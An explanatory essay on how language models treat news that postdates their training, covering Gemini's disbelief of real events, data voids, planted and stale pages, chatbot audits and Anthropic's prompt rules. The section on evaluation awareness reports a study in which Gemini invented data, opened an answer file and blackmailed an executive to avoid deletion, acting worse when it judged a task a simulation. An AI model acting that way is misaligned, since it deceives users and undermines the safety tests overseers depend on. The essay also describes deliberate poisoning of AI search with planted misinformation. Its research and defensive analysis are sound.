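These risks justify checking who published a story and whether other outlets confirm it, but not doubting the year, which almost every recent web page supports. A model that can't rule out a test loses little by treating credible news as real. The user gets a correct answer if the news is real, and a tester probably wanted to see what the model would do with real news anyway.

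### When a model thinks nothing is at stake

A model that mistakes its situation for fiction may be more likely to make things up. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a user who had Gemini convert a website as a coding agent. Gemini offered to add references for some claims about a war, but every link led to a missing page. It then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini chatbot gave the same user several good links. Language models also invent links for other reasons, so confusion about the date may not have been the cause.

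The risk is greater when an agent can act on people's data or send messages for them. Safety researchers often assume that models behave better when they detect a test. This appears to be true of some Claude models. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware*, a research update from 2026, found that it isn't always true of Gemini. The researchers used three sets of artificial tasks:

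| Tasks | What the model has to do | How it can misbehave | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODCV-Bench | Complete 40 tasks, such as preparing patient records for an audit | Invent the missing data | 400 |
| Secret Number | Find a number from 1 to 1,024 in 15 guesses, with hints that are wrong 30% of the time | Open the file that contains the answer | 60 |
| Agentic Misalignment | Handle email for a company where an executive is about to delete the model | Blackmail the executive over an affair | 100 |

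One AI judge assessed whether the model had acted ethically. Another read Gemini's full reasoning and scored it from 0 to 5 for signs that Gemini thought the situation was artificial. A score of 2 or more counted as clear awareness. Gemini acted unethically almost as often in runs with clear awareness as it did overall.

Gemini's behaviour varied with the kind of situation it suspected. It behaved better than its own average when it thought it was facing a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought it was solving a puzzle or taking part in a simulation without real consequences. In one simulation case it reasoned, "Or I can just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation". It sometimes misbehaved even after recognising an ethics test. In one such run it manipulated the data and called the task "an incredibly clever puzzle".

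Google DeepMind says it has no direct evidence that these beliefs caused the behaviour. The tasks could explain part of the pattern. Guessing a number looks more like a puzzle than keeping patient records does, and the hints are so unreliable that an honest player will usually fail, which makes cheating more tempting. The model might also be using "it's only a simulation" to justify something it was going to do anyway. The researchers think this unlikely, because companies usually judge a model in such tests by its actions, so an excuse in its private reasoning would bring little benefit.

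If these beliefs do affect behavior, they make safety tests harder to interpret. A model that suspects it is being tested for safety may behave better than it would in ordinary use, while one that thinks it is playing a game may behave worse. A bad result may still reflect a real risk, since a model that treats real situations as puzzles could do the same damage outside a test.

### Does disbelief about the date lead to suspicion of a test?

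A model can think real news is fake without thinking it is being evaluated, and vice versa. Gemini told Karpathy that he was playing a trick on it, which is different from thinking that its developer was evaluating it. In Google DeepMind's blackmail task, the plot made Gemini suspicious. In its reasoning, it called the affair, the strict deadline and a chief executive who couldn't be reached on a ten-hour flight "a classic puzzle setup". Its suspicion didn't depend on whether it knew the year.

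A few transcripts do connect the two. In the Charlie Kirk example, Gemini cited the 2026 date as a reason to think it was being tested. In one task in Google's safety report, the model learned that it was 6 am and then found that an email it had just sent was stamped 8 am. Gemini 3 Pro, which was in fact in a simulation, reasoned that this "might be a simulation artifact". The report also describes training runs in which the model faced seemingly contradictory or impossible situations. In one it wrote "My trust in reality is fading", and statements like this sometimes came with the thought that the environment might be unrealistic. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reports that Gemini 3 also suspected evaluations during ordinary use.

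These cases suggest that an unexpected date can make a model suspect a test, but they don't show that such a date makes it behave worse. Google looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because it thinks it is being tested, and found none in Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's study found worse behaviour but didn't vary the date. Researchers could test whether the date affects behaviour by running the same tasks with dates before and after the model's cutoff, then checking whether the model's beliefs about its situation and its actions change.

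### Newer models

The evidence about models released since mid-2026 is mostly indirect. Their training data tends to be more recent, which should make the news less surprising. Gemini 3.8 Flash was released five months after its stated cutoff. Gemini 3 Pro was probably released about ten months after its own, since *ECP-Bench* lists a January 2025 cutoff for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But some true reports could still be very surprising given Gemini 3.8 Flash's training data, on subjects where its knowledge may stop earlier.

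A model with an old cutoff can still accept recent news. In Walters and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 4 31B, whose training data ends in January 2025, did so when given the current page. But that experiment was about sport, and a footballer changing clubs is routine. The assassination of a well-known commentator or the capture of a president would be a harder test.

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) measures the share of genuine articles that a model labels fake, and compares entertainment stories with hard news. Researchers could use the same measure to compare routine and startling news from after a model's training cutoff, with and without the current date in the prompt. They would also need to read the model's reasoning, because Gemini often gave correct answers about events that its reasoning treated as fictional.

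## What happens when a model believes the first pages it finds?

Gemini wrongly doubted genuine news. A model that believes whatever its search returns will make the opposite mistake and accept false reports, especially in the first hours after an event. Anyone can post a rumour within minutes, but correcting it takes longer because somebody has to check the facts first.

### How long do false reports go unanswered?

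Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, studied 330 Twitter conversations about rumours from nine news stories in 2014 and 2015, including the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting and the Germanwings plane crash. Journalists on the team judged which rumours turned out to be true and looked for the tweet that settled each one. True rumours took a median of about two hours to settle, while false ones took more than 14 hours.

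Refuting a rumour is often harder than confirming it. One official announcement can confirm that a leader has died, but a denial may convince nobody until the leader appears. In March 2015, Vladimir Putin stayed out of public view for ten days, and people on Twitter speculated that he was ill or facing a coup. He spoke on the eleventh day and denied the rumours.

The real delays are probably longer than these figures, which leave out 103 conversations about rumours that nobody settled. The journalists found a deciding tweet for only 129 of the other 227 conversations.

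The difference in timing means a rumour becomes less likely to be true the longer it goes without confirmation. About 70% of the settled rumours were true, and the vast majority of those were confirmed within five hours. Suppose that 70 out of 100 rumours are true, and that after 14 hours people have confirmed 90% of the true ones and debunked half of the false ones. Seven true rumours and 15 false ones are still open, so an open rumour now has a 32% chance of being true. This applies only to rumours that somebody eventually settles.

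Counting posts for and against a rumour wouldn't help much in the meantime. Early tweets that supported an unsettled rumour got by far the most retweets, and tweets that denied one got the fewest, whether or not the rumour was true. News organisations usually wrote with certainty and cited evidence, but Zubiaga and colleagues found that they tended to support both rumours that later proved true and those that proved false.

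More recent figures come from Community Notes, a system in which users of X write corrections to misleading posts and other users vote on whether the corrections are helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median time from a post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the vote took another 7.2. Nearly 88% of the notes never got enough votes for a verdict, so readers never saw them as corrections. *Better with Experience* (2026) found shorter delays, with medians of 6–7 hours for the first note and another 6–7 for the verdict. People may correct false breaking news, such as a report of a bombing, faster than false health claims. But a chatbot that searches for a false claim six hours after it appears could easily find the claim and no correction. Even after someone writes a correction, the chatbot can't find it until the search engine indexes it.

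### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for a search query that returns few or no results. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) extended it to queries for which the available pages are "deeply problematic". According to the paper, most voids are harmless until something makes many people search for the same words at once. Few people had reason to search for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Before officials had released any information, people published false claims that left-wing groups were responsible, and searches for the town's name returned those claims.

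Nieman Lab (2019), summarizing the research, notes that a breaking-news void closes as journalists publish reliable reports. Until then, a search may find a false report more easily than a true one.

Guerra and colleagues tested how chatbots handle such voids by creating 56 of them. For each, they invented a harmless claim, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published a single AI-written page supporting it. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers. The first three rows of the table show how often the page appeared in an answer or its list of sources.

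| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page on an established website | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| Page on a new website that Google had indexed | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| Page on a new website left for crawlers to find | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers that cited or used the page's content, all websites | 27% | 33% | 29% |
| Share of those answers that included a warning | 33% | 18% | 31% |

Overall, the planted page appeared in 31% of answers, but some of these included a warning that nobody else had confirmed the claim. About 22% of answers (109 of 504) repeated the page's content without any warning.

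Guerra and colleagues found no sign that the choice of chatbot made a large difference overall. On the established website, however, Gemini picked up pages twice as often as ChatGPT. The study used only one such website, so the gap may reflect how each company's search tool treated that site.

Asking sceptically helped a little. The page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference that could be chance. Warnings were more common with sceptical questions, at 41% against 16%. Users who express doubt about a claim will still often get an answer that repeats it without a warning.

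Of the five kinds of void in the study, those attached to a recent news event were the easiest to exploit, with odds of success about 3.6 times the average. The researchers suggest that search tools favour recent pages, but their data can't confirm this. The test didn't reproduce the first hours of a crisis, since the events were mostly trade shows and conferences, and the pages had been online for more than three weeks. The page for a claim about one heavily covered story, the release of the Jeffrey Epstein files, appeared in only one of nine answers. This fits the idea that plentiful coverage closes a void, though it is only one claim.

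Some of the questions also assumed the invented claim was true, like the false-premise questions Suzgun and colleagues wrote. A chatbot asked "Why are so many small aircraft painted all red?" is being asked to explain something false.

These results affect how much a system should trust a report it finds. In the earlier example of a head of state's death, finding a report after one hour raised the claim's probability from 50% to 93%. That calculation assumed that only 2% of false claims would have a report to find. If half of the false claims users ask about instead had a page supporting them, and search found those pages 42% of the time, as it did for the indexed pages in this study, finding a report would raise the probability to only about 56%.

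### Audits of deployed chatbots

Full Fact tested chatbots on false claims circulating in Britain. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutrally worded question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown.

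Its list contains 33 errors from before publication and six from afterwards. Some entries cover several models. Five of the six later errors were repeats. In the new one, Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said that he wasn't the mayor.

Many other answers improved once a fact-check was published. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken aircraft window corrected its answer. After a fact-check of a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model changed their answers, but two other Gemini models kept calling the image real. Some models therefore either don't find a published correction or don't use it.

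By my count, 27 of the 33 early errors were about what a picture or video showed, rather than whether an event had happened.

 

Text search is poorly suited to that question, and OpenAI objected that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the image files. Models also made the opposite mistake, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

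Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel. It said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. But Full Fact's own articles were online by then, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have answered in the first hours.

In an audit reported in August, NewsGuard found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 24% of the time, while seven Chinese ones failed 53% of the time (Lin and Blachez, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, 2026). The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which NewsGuard counts as a failure.

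Counting non-answers as failures can reverse a trend. In August 2024, chatbots in a NewsGuard audit repeated false claims 18% of the time and declined to answer 31% of the time, for a failure rate of 49%. A year later they always answered, and they repeated false claims 35% of the time. The failure rate had therefore fallen from 49% to 35%, even though the chatbots repeated false claims nearly twice as often. When no reliable source has yet addressed a claim, declining to judge it may be the best answer.

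Timing also makes the audits hard to compare. Full Fact asked its first questions before its own correction existed. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread, and its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating a test later will give different results because chatbots start to cite new debunks. A low failure rate on an old, widely debunked claim is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot will handle a new one. The audits also word their questions differently. Full Fact's were neutral, while NewsGuard also uses leading questions and prompts that imitate someone trying to produce propaganda.

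### The president who hadn't died

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature showed users a false claim that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The claim came from a story in which he caught the disease from Vice President Vance, who had also died of it. Dellinger (2026) explains in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that Vance's death from rabies was a favourite invention of a Reddit group that writes misinformation for AI models to absorb.

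The answer cited two sources, which made it look corroborated. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), one was a false article on a site called WKNA49 and the other was an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and it fixed the result.

The lack of other coverage should have been enough to reject this story. When journalists reported the error on 25 June, the president had supposedly been dead for 18 days. Suppose the WKNA49 article multiplied the claim's odds by 50. If a search had a 99% chance of finding coverage by major outlets after a real death, finding none would multiply the odds by about 0.01. Together, the article and the missing coverage would halve the odds the claim had before the search. A system that weighs only the pages it has found will leave out the missing coverage.

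### When the only pages are old

Search can also mislead a model by returning pages that were true when written but are now out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 cases in which the correct answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, US courts deferred to government agencies' interpretations of unclear laws for four decades, until the Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024.

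The researchers first asked models each question without any documents, then added one outdated document and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. When a neutral label gave the document's year, correct answers became wrong on 30% of the questions for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. These comparisons used only about 50 questions per model, but the increase was large for both models.

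Greater knowledge didn't keep models from following outdated documents. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document. The models followed current documents 97–100% of the time, so they could use documents but had trouble telling which ones still applied.

Developers can address Gemini's disbelief by telling the model to trust search results over its memory. This will make it more likely to accept real news, but also more likely to accept an old page as current.

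Breaking news differs from the experiment because the model has no memory of the new fact to abandon. If a minister resigned this morning, last week's articles still list her as the minister, and they would exist whether or not she had resigned. A model that treats those articles as current will deny the resignation more confidently than if the search had returned nothing.

Showing a model the date isn't enough to prevent this. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of their cases and kept the document the same while moving the date of the question from before the change to after it. The models' answers shifted only slightly. When the prompt stated when the document stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched its answer correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

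The writer of a news article can't give it such an expiry date, because they don't know when the minister will resign. A search tool could still state that an article from 3 May is no evidence about who held office on 10 May. The experiment suggests that large models might follow such an explicit rule, though it didn't test this one. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors by only 5–10 percentage points, and can increase them if the dates are wrong. It also can't help until the index has a newer document.

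### What makes an early report credible?

The number of pages that repeat a story is a poor guide to whether it is true. NewsGuard says that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, an average of about 17,400 articles per claim. Each claim would rank among the best-supported stories on the web if support were measured by counting matching pages.

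Researchers disagree about whether such claims reach chatbots' answers because of this volume. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a small study, found little evidence that they do. It suggests that chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites when credible sources haven't covered a topic. The single pages that Guerra and colleagues planted show that a lack of coverage can be enough, even without a large number of articles. Either way, the articles have one origin and should count as one source.

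Independent reports are much stronger evidence than copies. Suppose an outlet has a 50% chance of reporting a real event in its first hour and a 2% chance of reporting a false one. Its report multiplies the odds by 25, which raises the probability of a claim from 1% to about 20%. If a second, equally reliable outlet confirms the event through its own reporters, the probability rises to 86%. If 20 websites copy the first outlet instead, the probability stays at 20%, because they would have copied a mistake just as readily. A system that counted the original and two of the copies as independent would reach 99.4%.

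A report from a single trusted outlet can still be false. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post that bombs had hit the White House and injured President Obama, and stock markets reacted. Other outlets had reporters at the White House, and none of them had seen an explosion. A model can look for independent confirmation by tracing each article to whoever first made the claim and checking how they knew.

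A report is easier to check when it names its source. Other journalists can call "a hospital spokesperson, speaking outside the building", while "reports say" may lead back to an anonymous post. Official confirmation is stronger still when the officials know what happened and have little reason to lie. For example, a government is more credible when it admits to losing a ship than when it claims to have sunk an enemy's.

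These tests apply to each claim separately, even within one story. Trump's announcement officially confirmed Maduro's capture, but it did not authenticate the photographs of him under guard that spread soon afterwards.

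## What should a model say about a claim it cannot yet confirm?

In the first hours after an event, a system can check its sources carefully and still not know whether a claim is true, but the user wants an answer. AI companies handle this mostly through the system prompt, which is the instructions the company places before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the core prompts for its Claude apps, so its rule is the easiest to examine.

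### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page with the prompts in English, puts the end of that model's reliable knowledge at May 2026. Anthropic tells Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would if talking to someone from today's date, which the app fills in. If a user asks who holds an office, Claude should give the latest name it has, warn that it may be out of date and suggest a web search. Under the prompt, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it can't verify without search.

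Imagining the person from May helps because someone who travelled from May to December would expect to have missed seven months of news. A model that reasons this way is less likely to mistake real news for fiction, as Gemini did. Google's developer documentation suggests a simpler remedy, to state the current year and the model's knowledge cutoff in the prompt. This doesn't always work, since Gemini once took the date in its prompt as further evidence that it was being tested.

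The Opus 5 prompt also contains a notice about one event after the cutoff. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both to comply with US export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The notice includes these dates, a link to the company's statement, and instructions for Claude to confirm the suspension if asked, rather than deny it, and to look for newer information when it can search. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks Anthropic's prompts, says the notice is meant to keep Claude from answering incorrectly about the export controls.

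Anthropic evidently didn't think the general rule was enough here. Under that rule, Claude would at best have declined to say whether its own maker had withdrawn two products. A notice solves that problem for one event, but someone has to foresee the question and write the notice, and a prompt has room for only a few of the thousands of events after a cutoff.

The published prompts also don't tell Claude what to conclude when a search finds nothing. The app adds separate instructions for web search and other tools, which Anthropic doesn't publish, according to Claude Fable 5.1's own account of its prompt in Willison (2026), *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. An unofficial copy of a fuller prompt, posted on Diffchecker as *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, tells Claude to search before answering any factual question about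 the present day, however confident it is. If the copy is genuine, this instruction addresses the skipped searches that may have caused the false denials about Venezuela.

Anthropic's app prompts don't apply to developers who build their own products on Claude, so those developers don't get even the published rule and have to write their own.

OpenAI takes a more general approach in its *Model Spec* (2025), which outlines how it wants its models to behave. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules in an earlier version, which include "Express uncertainty". In that version, the rule was only a guideline, the level that users and developers could override most easily, while the rules against lying and factual errors ranked one level higher. A general rule about uncertainty lets a model say that a claim is probably true or probably false, which Anthropic's rule doesn't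 clearly allow.

### How Anthropic's rule changed

Most of the earlier wordings are in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), an archive that goes back to July 2024. The last row of this table comes from Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Prompt | What Claude should do about events after its cutoff |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, July 2024 | Answer as an informed person from the cutoff month would |
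| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, September 2024 | Also, never call such events "unverified or rumors", and state the cutoff |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Also, never imply that they are inaccurate, and discuss them "without ever confirming or denying" them |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Say that it "can't know either way" |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Neither agree with nor deny claims about them |
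| Claude Sonnet 4.5, November 2025 | Avoid agreeing or denying, because search may be off, and suggest turning it on |
| Claude Fable 5, released June 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny claims that it can't verify without search |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Also, say so when it can't verify a name, figure or other fact |

The September 2024 change was probably a response to Claude calling real events rumours. The word "unverified" is misleading because it can describe two situations. A newspaper that calls a report unverified usually means that journalists looked into it and couldn't confirm it, whereas a model without search hasn't looked into anything. The model can instead say "I can't verify this", which describes only its own position.

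The rule is narrower in the later versions. In 2024, Claude had no search tool, so it could never check a claim about a later event. By November 2025, the rule included the reason that Claude can't verify such claims if search is off. The 2026 wording makes this condition part of the rule, so the rule seems to stop applying once Claude has searched.

From May 2025, the prompts also stated that Donald Trump had won the 2024 election and was president. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that without this note Claude would deny that Trump was president, partly because it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won in 2020. Anthropic dropped the note in April 2026 for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026. For Claude Sonnet 4, both the election and the inauguration fell before the stated cutoff of the end of January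 2025, so the rule about later events didn't cover them, even though the model's knowledge of the last few months before the cutoff was probably thin. A cautious developer would also apply the rule to events from some months before the stated cutoff.

### What is wrong with "neither confirm nor deny"?

A model that follows the rule avoids false denials, but the rule treats all claims about later events alike. Suppose one user says that an unpopular finance minister resigned last week, and another says that aliens landed in Ohio. A model without search can't verify either claim, so a strict reading of the rule gives both users the same answer. The informed person from May would find the resignation easy to believe and the landing almost impossible, and would answer the two users differently, so the two halves of Anthropic's instruction conflict.

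A looser reading avoids the conflict, since "that's quite likely, but I can't check" neither confirms nor denies anything. Anthropic may intend this reading. But in the October 2024 prompt, Anthropic also told Claude not to speculate about current events, which supports the strict reading, and the current wording doesn't make clear which reading is correct.

A model that says only what it can confirm can withhold something useful. Someone about to leave for the airport might ask whether the baggage handlers are on strike. An answer that the model can't know doesn't help them. If the handlers had voted to strike before the model's training cutoff, the model could say that a strike is fairly likely and suggest checking the airport's website before leaving.

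A model can mislead users by saying that it can "neither confirm nor deny" a claim. Governments say this when they know the answer and want to keep it secret, so people often take it as a hint that the claim is true. A model should instead say that it has no information from after a certain date, so that users don't think it is hiding something.

These objections have good replies. The rule is one sentence long and works in millions of conversations. Unlike a rule based on probabilities, it doesn't require knowing the chance that a search would have found a report, which nobody has measured well.

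The rule also makes the model harder to manipulate. If a model raises its estimate whenever a user claims to have watched the funeral on television, a prankster can make that claim and post a screenshot of the model agreeing that an actor has probably died. A model that never gives an estimate can't be tricked this way. The rule protects only against false claims made in the conversation, because a prankster can also plant a web page for the model's search to find.

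The best reply is that models may be bad at estimating probabilities. When a well-calibrated model calls claims 20% likely, about 20% of them turn out to be true. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's verdicts on claims from 2025 had almost no relation to the truth when it couldn't search. A figure of 15% from such a model would look like a measurement but be worthless. Anthropic's rule is better than guessing for such a model with search off, though the rule could still have an exception for claims as implausible as alien landings. This argument is much weaker for a model that has just run a good search.

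### A rule based on costs

To choose between a verdict and a hedge, a developer has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that a wrong verdict costs 10 units, whether it is a false denial or a false acceptance. A hedge costs 2, because the user has to read more and may still have to check elsewhere. These numbers are invented for illustration. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the expected costs are:

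- **Deny:** 10 × p
- **Affirm:** 10 × (1 − p)
- **Hedge:** 2

Denying has a lower expected loss than hedging when p is below 20%, and affirming has a lower expected loss than hedging when p is above 80%. In between, the model should hedge. The table applies these thresholds to claims from the delay model described earlier, which all start at p = 50%.

| Situation | p | Cost of denying | Cost of affirming | Cheapest answer |
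|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state's death, nothing found after one hour | 42% | 4.2 | 5.8 | Hedge |
| Head of state's death, nothing found after two days | 11% | 1.1 | 8.9 | Deny |
| The same, with a 20% chance that the search tool is broken | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7 | Hedge |
| Minor local event, nothing found after two days | 45% | 4.5 | 5.5 | Hedge |
| Head of state's death, report found after one hour | 93% | 9.3 | 0.7 | Affirm |

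The third row shows that a modest doubt about the search tool is enough to change the answer from denial, so a developer who wants the model to deny claims needs to know that the tool works. Even when denial has the lowest expected loss, a claim with an 11% chance of being true means that about one denial in nine will be wrong. The model should therefore give its reasons, so that a better-informed user can find the mistake.

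A model does better by giving verdicts than by always hedging only if more than 80% of its verdicts are right, because each hedge carries a penalty of 2 and each wrong verdict a penalty of 10. Suppose a badly calibrated model gives each claim in a group a 10% chance of being true, when 40% of them are. It will deny them all, for an average penalty of 4, when hedging would have kept the penalty to 2. Developers can test for this by having a model judge a few hundred recent claims, half of them true, and counting how often its confident verdicts are correct.

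### What if the stakes are higher?

With thresholds of 20% and 80%, a model can falsely deny very important news. In an earlier example, a user's claim raised the probability that a leader had died to 17%, and an empty search an hour after the death lowered it to 13%. Both are below 20%, so under the rule the model would deny the death before and after searching. The probability that a president had been captured might start lower still, so the rule could justify ChatGPT's reply that Maduro's capture "didn't happen".

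The mistake is to assume that all false denials are equally harmful. Denying the biggest news of the year misleads many users, and a user who can see the news on television will stop trusting the chatbot. If the harm from such a denial is set at 50 instead of 10, the model should deny the claim only when the probability that it is true is below 4%, so at 13% it should hedge.

Let p be the probability that the claim is true, and let D, A and h be the losses from a false denial, a false acceptance and a hedge. The model should deny the claim when p is below h / D and affirm it when p is above 1 − h / A. If the first threshold is higher than the second, hedging is never worthwhile.

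| Question | False denial | False acceptance | Hedge | Deny below | Affirm above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard case | 10 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Should I sell my shares because of this news? | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 98% |
| Has this private person died? | 10 | 50 | 2 | 20% | 96% |
| Has the council told us to evacuate? | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.2% | 80% |

When both kinds of mistake are more serious, the model should hedge over a wider range of probabilities. If the harm from a wrong verdict is 100, the two-day case at 11% is no longer safe to deny, because the expected harm is 11. When only one kind of mistake is more serious, only one threshold moves. With an evacuation order, the model should be much more cautious about saying "no" but no more cautious than usual about saying "yes".

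Hedging becomes riskier as the stakes rise, though. If a model tells someone it can't confirm an evacuation order and they stay home, the hedge could do as much harm as a denial. In such cases, the model's advice about what to do matters more than its judgment of whether the claim is true.

### Searching again, waiting and hedging bets

Sometimes the model should get better evidence first instead of giving any of the three answers right away. This is worthwhile if the new evidence is likely to change the answer.

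One hour after the head of state's alleged death, a second search lowers the expected loss only from 2 to about 1.97, because it will almost never find anything new. After two days, a second, different search lowers it from about 1.1 to 0.35. A model should usually run one more search before denying a claim.

Waiting helps most in the first hour. Suppose the user doesn't need an answer until two days after the alleged death. There is about a 37% chance that a search will then find a report. If it doesn't, the probability that the claim is true falls to 9%, and the model can deny it. The expected loss from waiting is about 0.6, compared with 2 for a hedge now, so waiting is better if the delay adds a loss of less than 1.4 for the user. (These figures ignore false reports.) A chatbot can also hedge now and offer to check again later.

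Many users don't need a verdict because they can choose an action that works either way. Someone writing to a minister who may have resigned can address the letter to the office instead of the person. Someone who hears that an airline may soon collapse can book a refundable ticket. AI agents can take the same approach. If a user asks an agent to send condolences to the family of a colleague who has reportedly died, and the agent can't confirm the death, it can draft the message and ask the user before sending it, because a condolence letter is hard to take back if the colleague is still alive.

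In the evacuation case, the model should advise the user to get ready to leave at once and call the emergency services' information line on the way out, because the user loses only an evening if leaving proves unnecessary.

### Three sample answers

A good answer to an unconfirmed claim covers what the model searched, how recent the results were, what the lack of reports means in this case, and what would settle the question. It can be short. The prompt for Fable 5.1 calls for brief caveats, with most of the response on the main answer, and Anthropic is right that long disclaimers hide the useful part. Each of these samples starts with the answer.

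In the first case, a user says at about 10 am that an hour ago foreign troops captured the president of Norland, the fictional country from an earlier example.

> I can't tell yet whether this has happened. I searched for the president's name and the capital at 10:05, but the newest article I found is from 8:40, before the time you mention. My search would probably have missed the news even if it's true, so the lack of results means very little. A statement from either government, or reports from two news agencies with their own reporters there, would settle it. A live news site is likely to have those before I do.

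Because the newest result is older than the alleged event, the answer avoids phrases such as "no credible reports", which would suggest the search had been a fair test of the claim. It also gives no percentage, because the model has little basis for one. If the search had returned several articles from 9:55 about an ordinary morning in the capital, the model could have said they counted somewhat against the claim.

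In the second case, a user says that a small Welsh town appointed a new head librarian last week.

> I couldn't find an announcement, but that's no reason to doubt it. The newest staff notice on the council's website is from March. Two regional papers have stories from this morning, but they rarely cover appointments like this one. The library could confirm it by phone. If you're writing to the new librarian, a letter addressed to "The Head Librarian" will reach the right person.

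This search was more up to date than the first, but that hardly matters because probably nobody has reported the appointment. The claim is also ordinary and the user has no obvious reason to invent it, so a model could reasonably go further and say it's probably true.

In the third case, a user says that a world-famous singer died last month.

> No, she almost certainly hasn't died. I searched for her name with "died" and "obituary", and I checked her Wikipedia page and two news agencies. The results run up to yesterday and none of them mentions her death. Obituaries of someone so famous would have appeared within hours, so finding none after a month is strong evidence that she's alive. If you saw this somewhere and can send me the link, I'll look into where it came from.

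Hedging here would be a mistake, since it would make a hoax look like an open question. Inviting the user to send a link is still useful because they may have confused the singer with someone with the same name.

A model without search couldn't give any of these answers, even the one about the famous singer. It should say when its information ends and that it hasn't searched, without suggesting that it would have information about the event if it had happened. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* warns users that Claude "may get confused when prompted about current events" and advises them to check the sources it cites. Users can follow that advice only if the answer makes clear whether the model searched.

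### How journalists handle unconfirmed claims

News agencies have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI companies have. When they can't confirm something important, they often report who said it and add that they couldn't immediately verify it. Readers then know where the claim came from and that the agency hasn't established whether it's true. A chatbot can do the same with a report from a single outlet, for example by naming the outlet and saying that no other reporters have confirmed the story.

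Newsrooms are especially careful about deaths. On 8 January 2011, after a gunman shot US congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in Arizona, NPR reported that she had died. Other major outlets repeated the report, but she survived. Reporting a real death half an hour late does little damage, while announcing the death of a living person hurts the family and is hard to undo. The same reasoning raised the threshold for affirming a death to 96% in the table above.

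An editor who can't confirm a rumour can publish nothing, so newspapers' caution about affirming claims rarely leads them to print false denials. A chatbot has to reply to a direct question, and if it tends to avoid saying "yes" and can't hedge, it may answer "no" instead.

Fact-checkers can also choose their claims and spend days checking them. The American fact-checking site Snopes rates a claim "Unproven" when there is too little evidence either way. PolitiFact, another American site, puts the burden of proof on the speaker, so a politician who can't support a claim may get a poor rating even if nobody has disproved it. That rule is fair to politicians, who should have evidence before they speak, but it would be a bad rule for a chatbot in the first hour of a crisis, when a user who heard an explosion can't be expected to prove it.

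Journalists also put times on what they write, and often list what they know separately from what they don't. A live page might say that police had confirmed no deaths "as of 9:15". A chatbot's answer needs a time even more, because people copy it into messages and post screenshots of it long after the facts have changed. Unlike "there are no reports", the reply "I found no reports as of 10:05" remains accurate after confirmation arrives at 10:30.

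News organisations update their stories and publish corrections, but a user whose chatbot couldn't confirm a claim at ten o'clock usually has to ask again to learn that it has since been confirmed. A company could fix this by letting the chatbot repeat the search a few hours later and send the user the result.

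## Can models be taught to hedge about recent events and still be useful?

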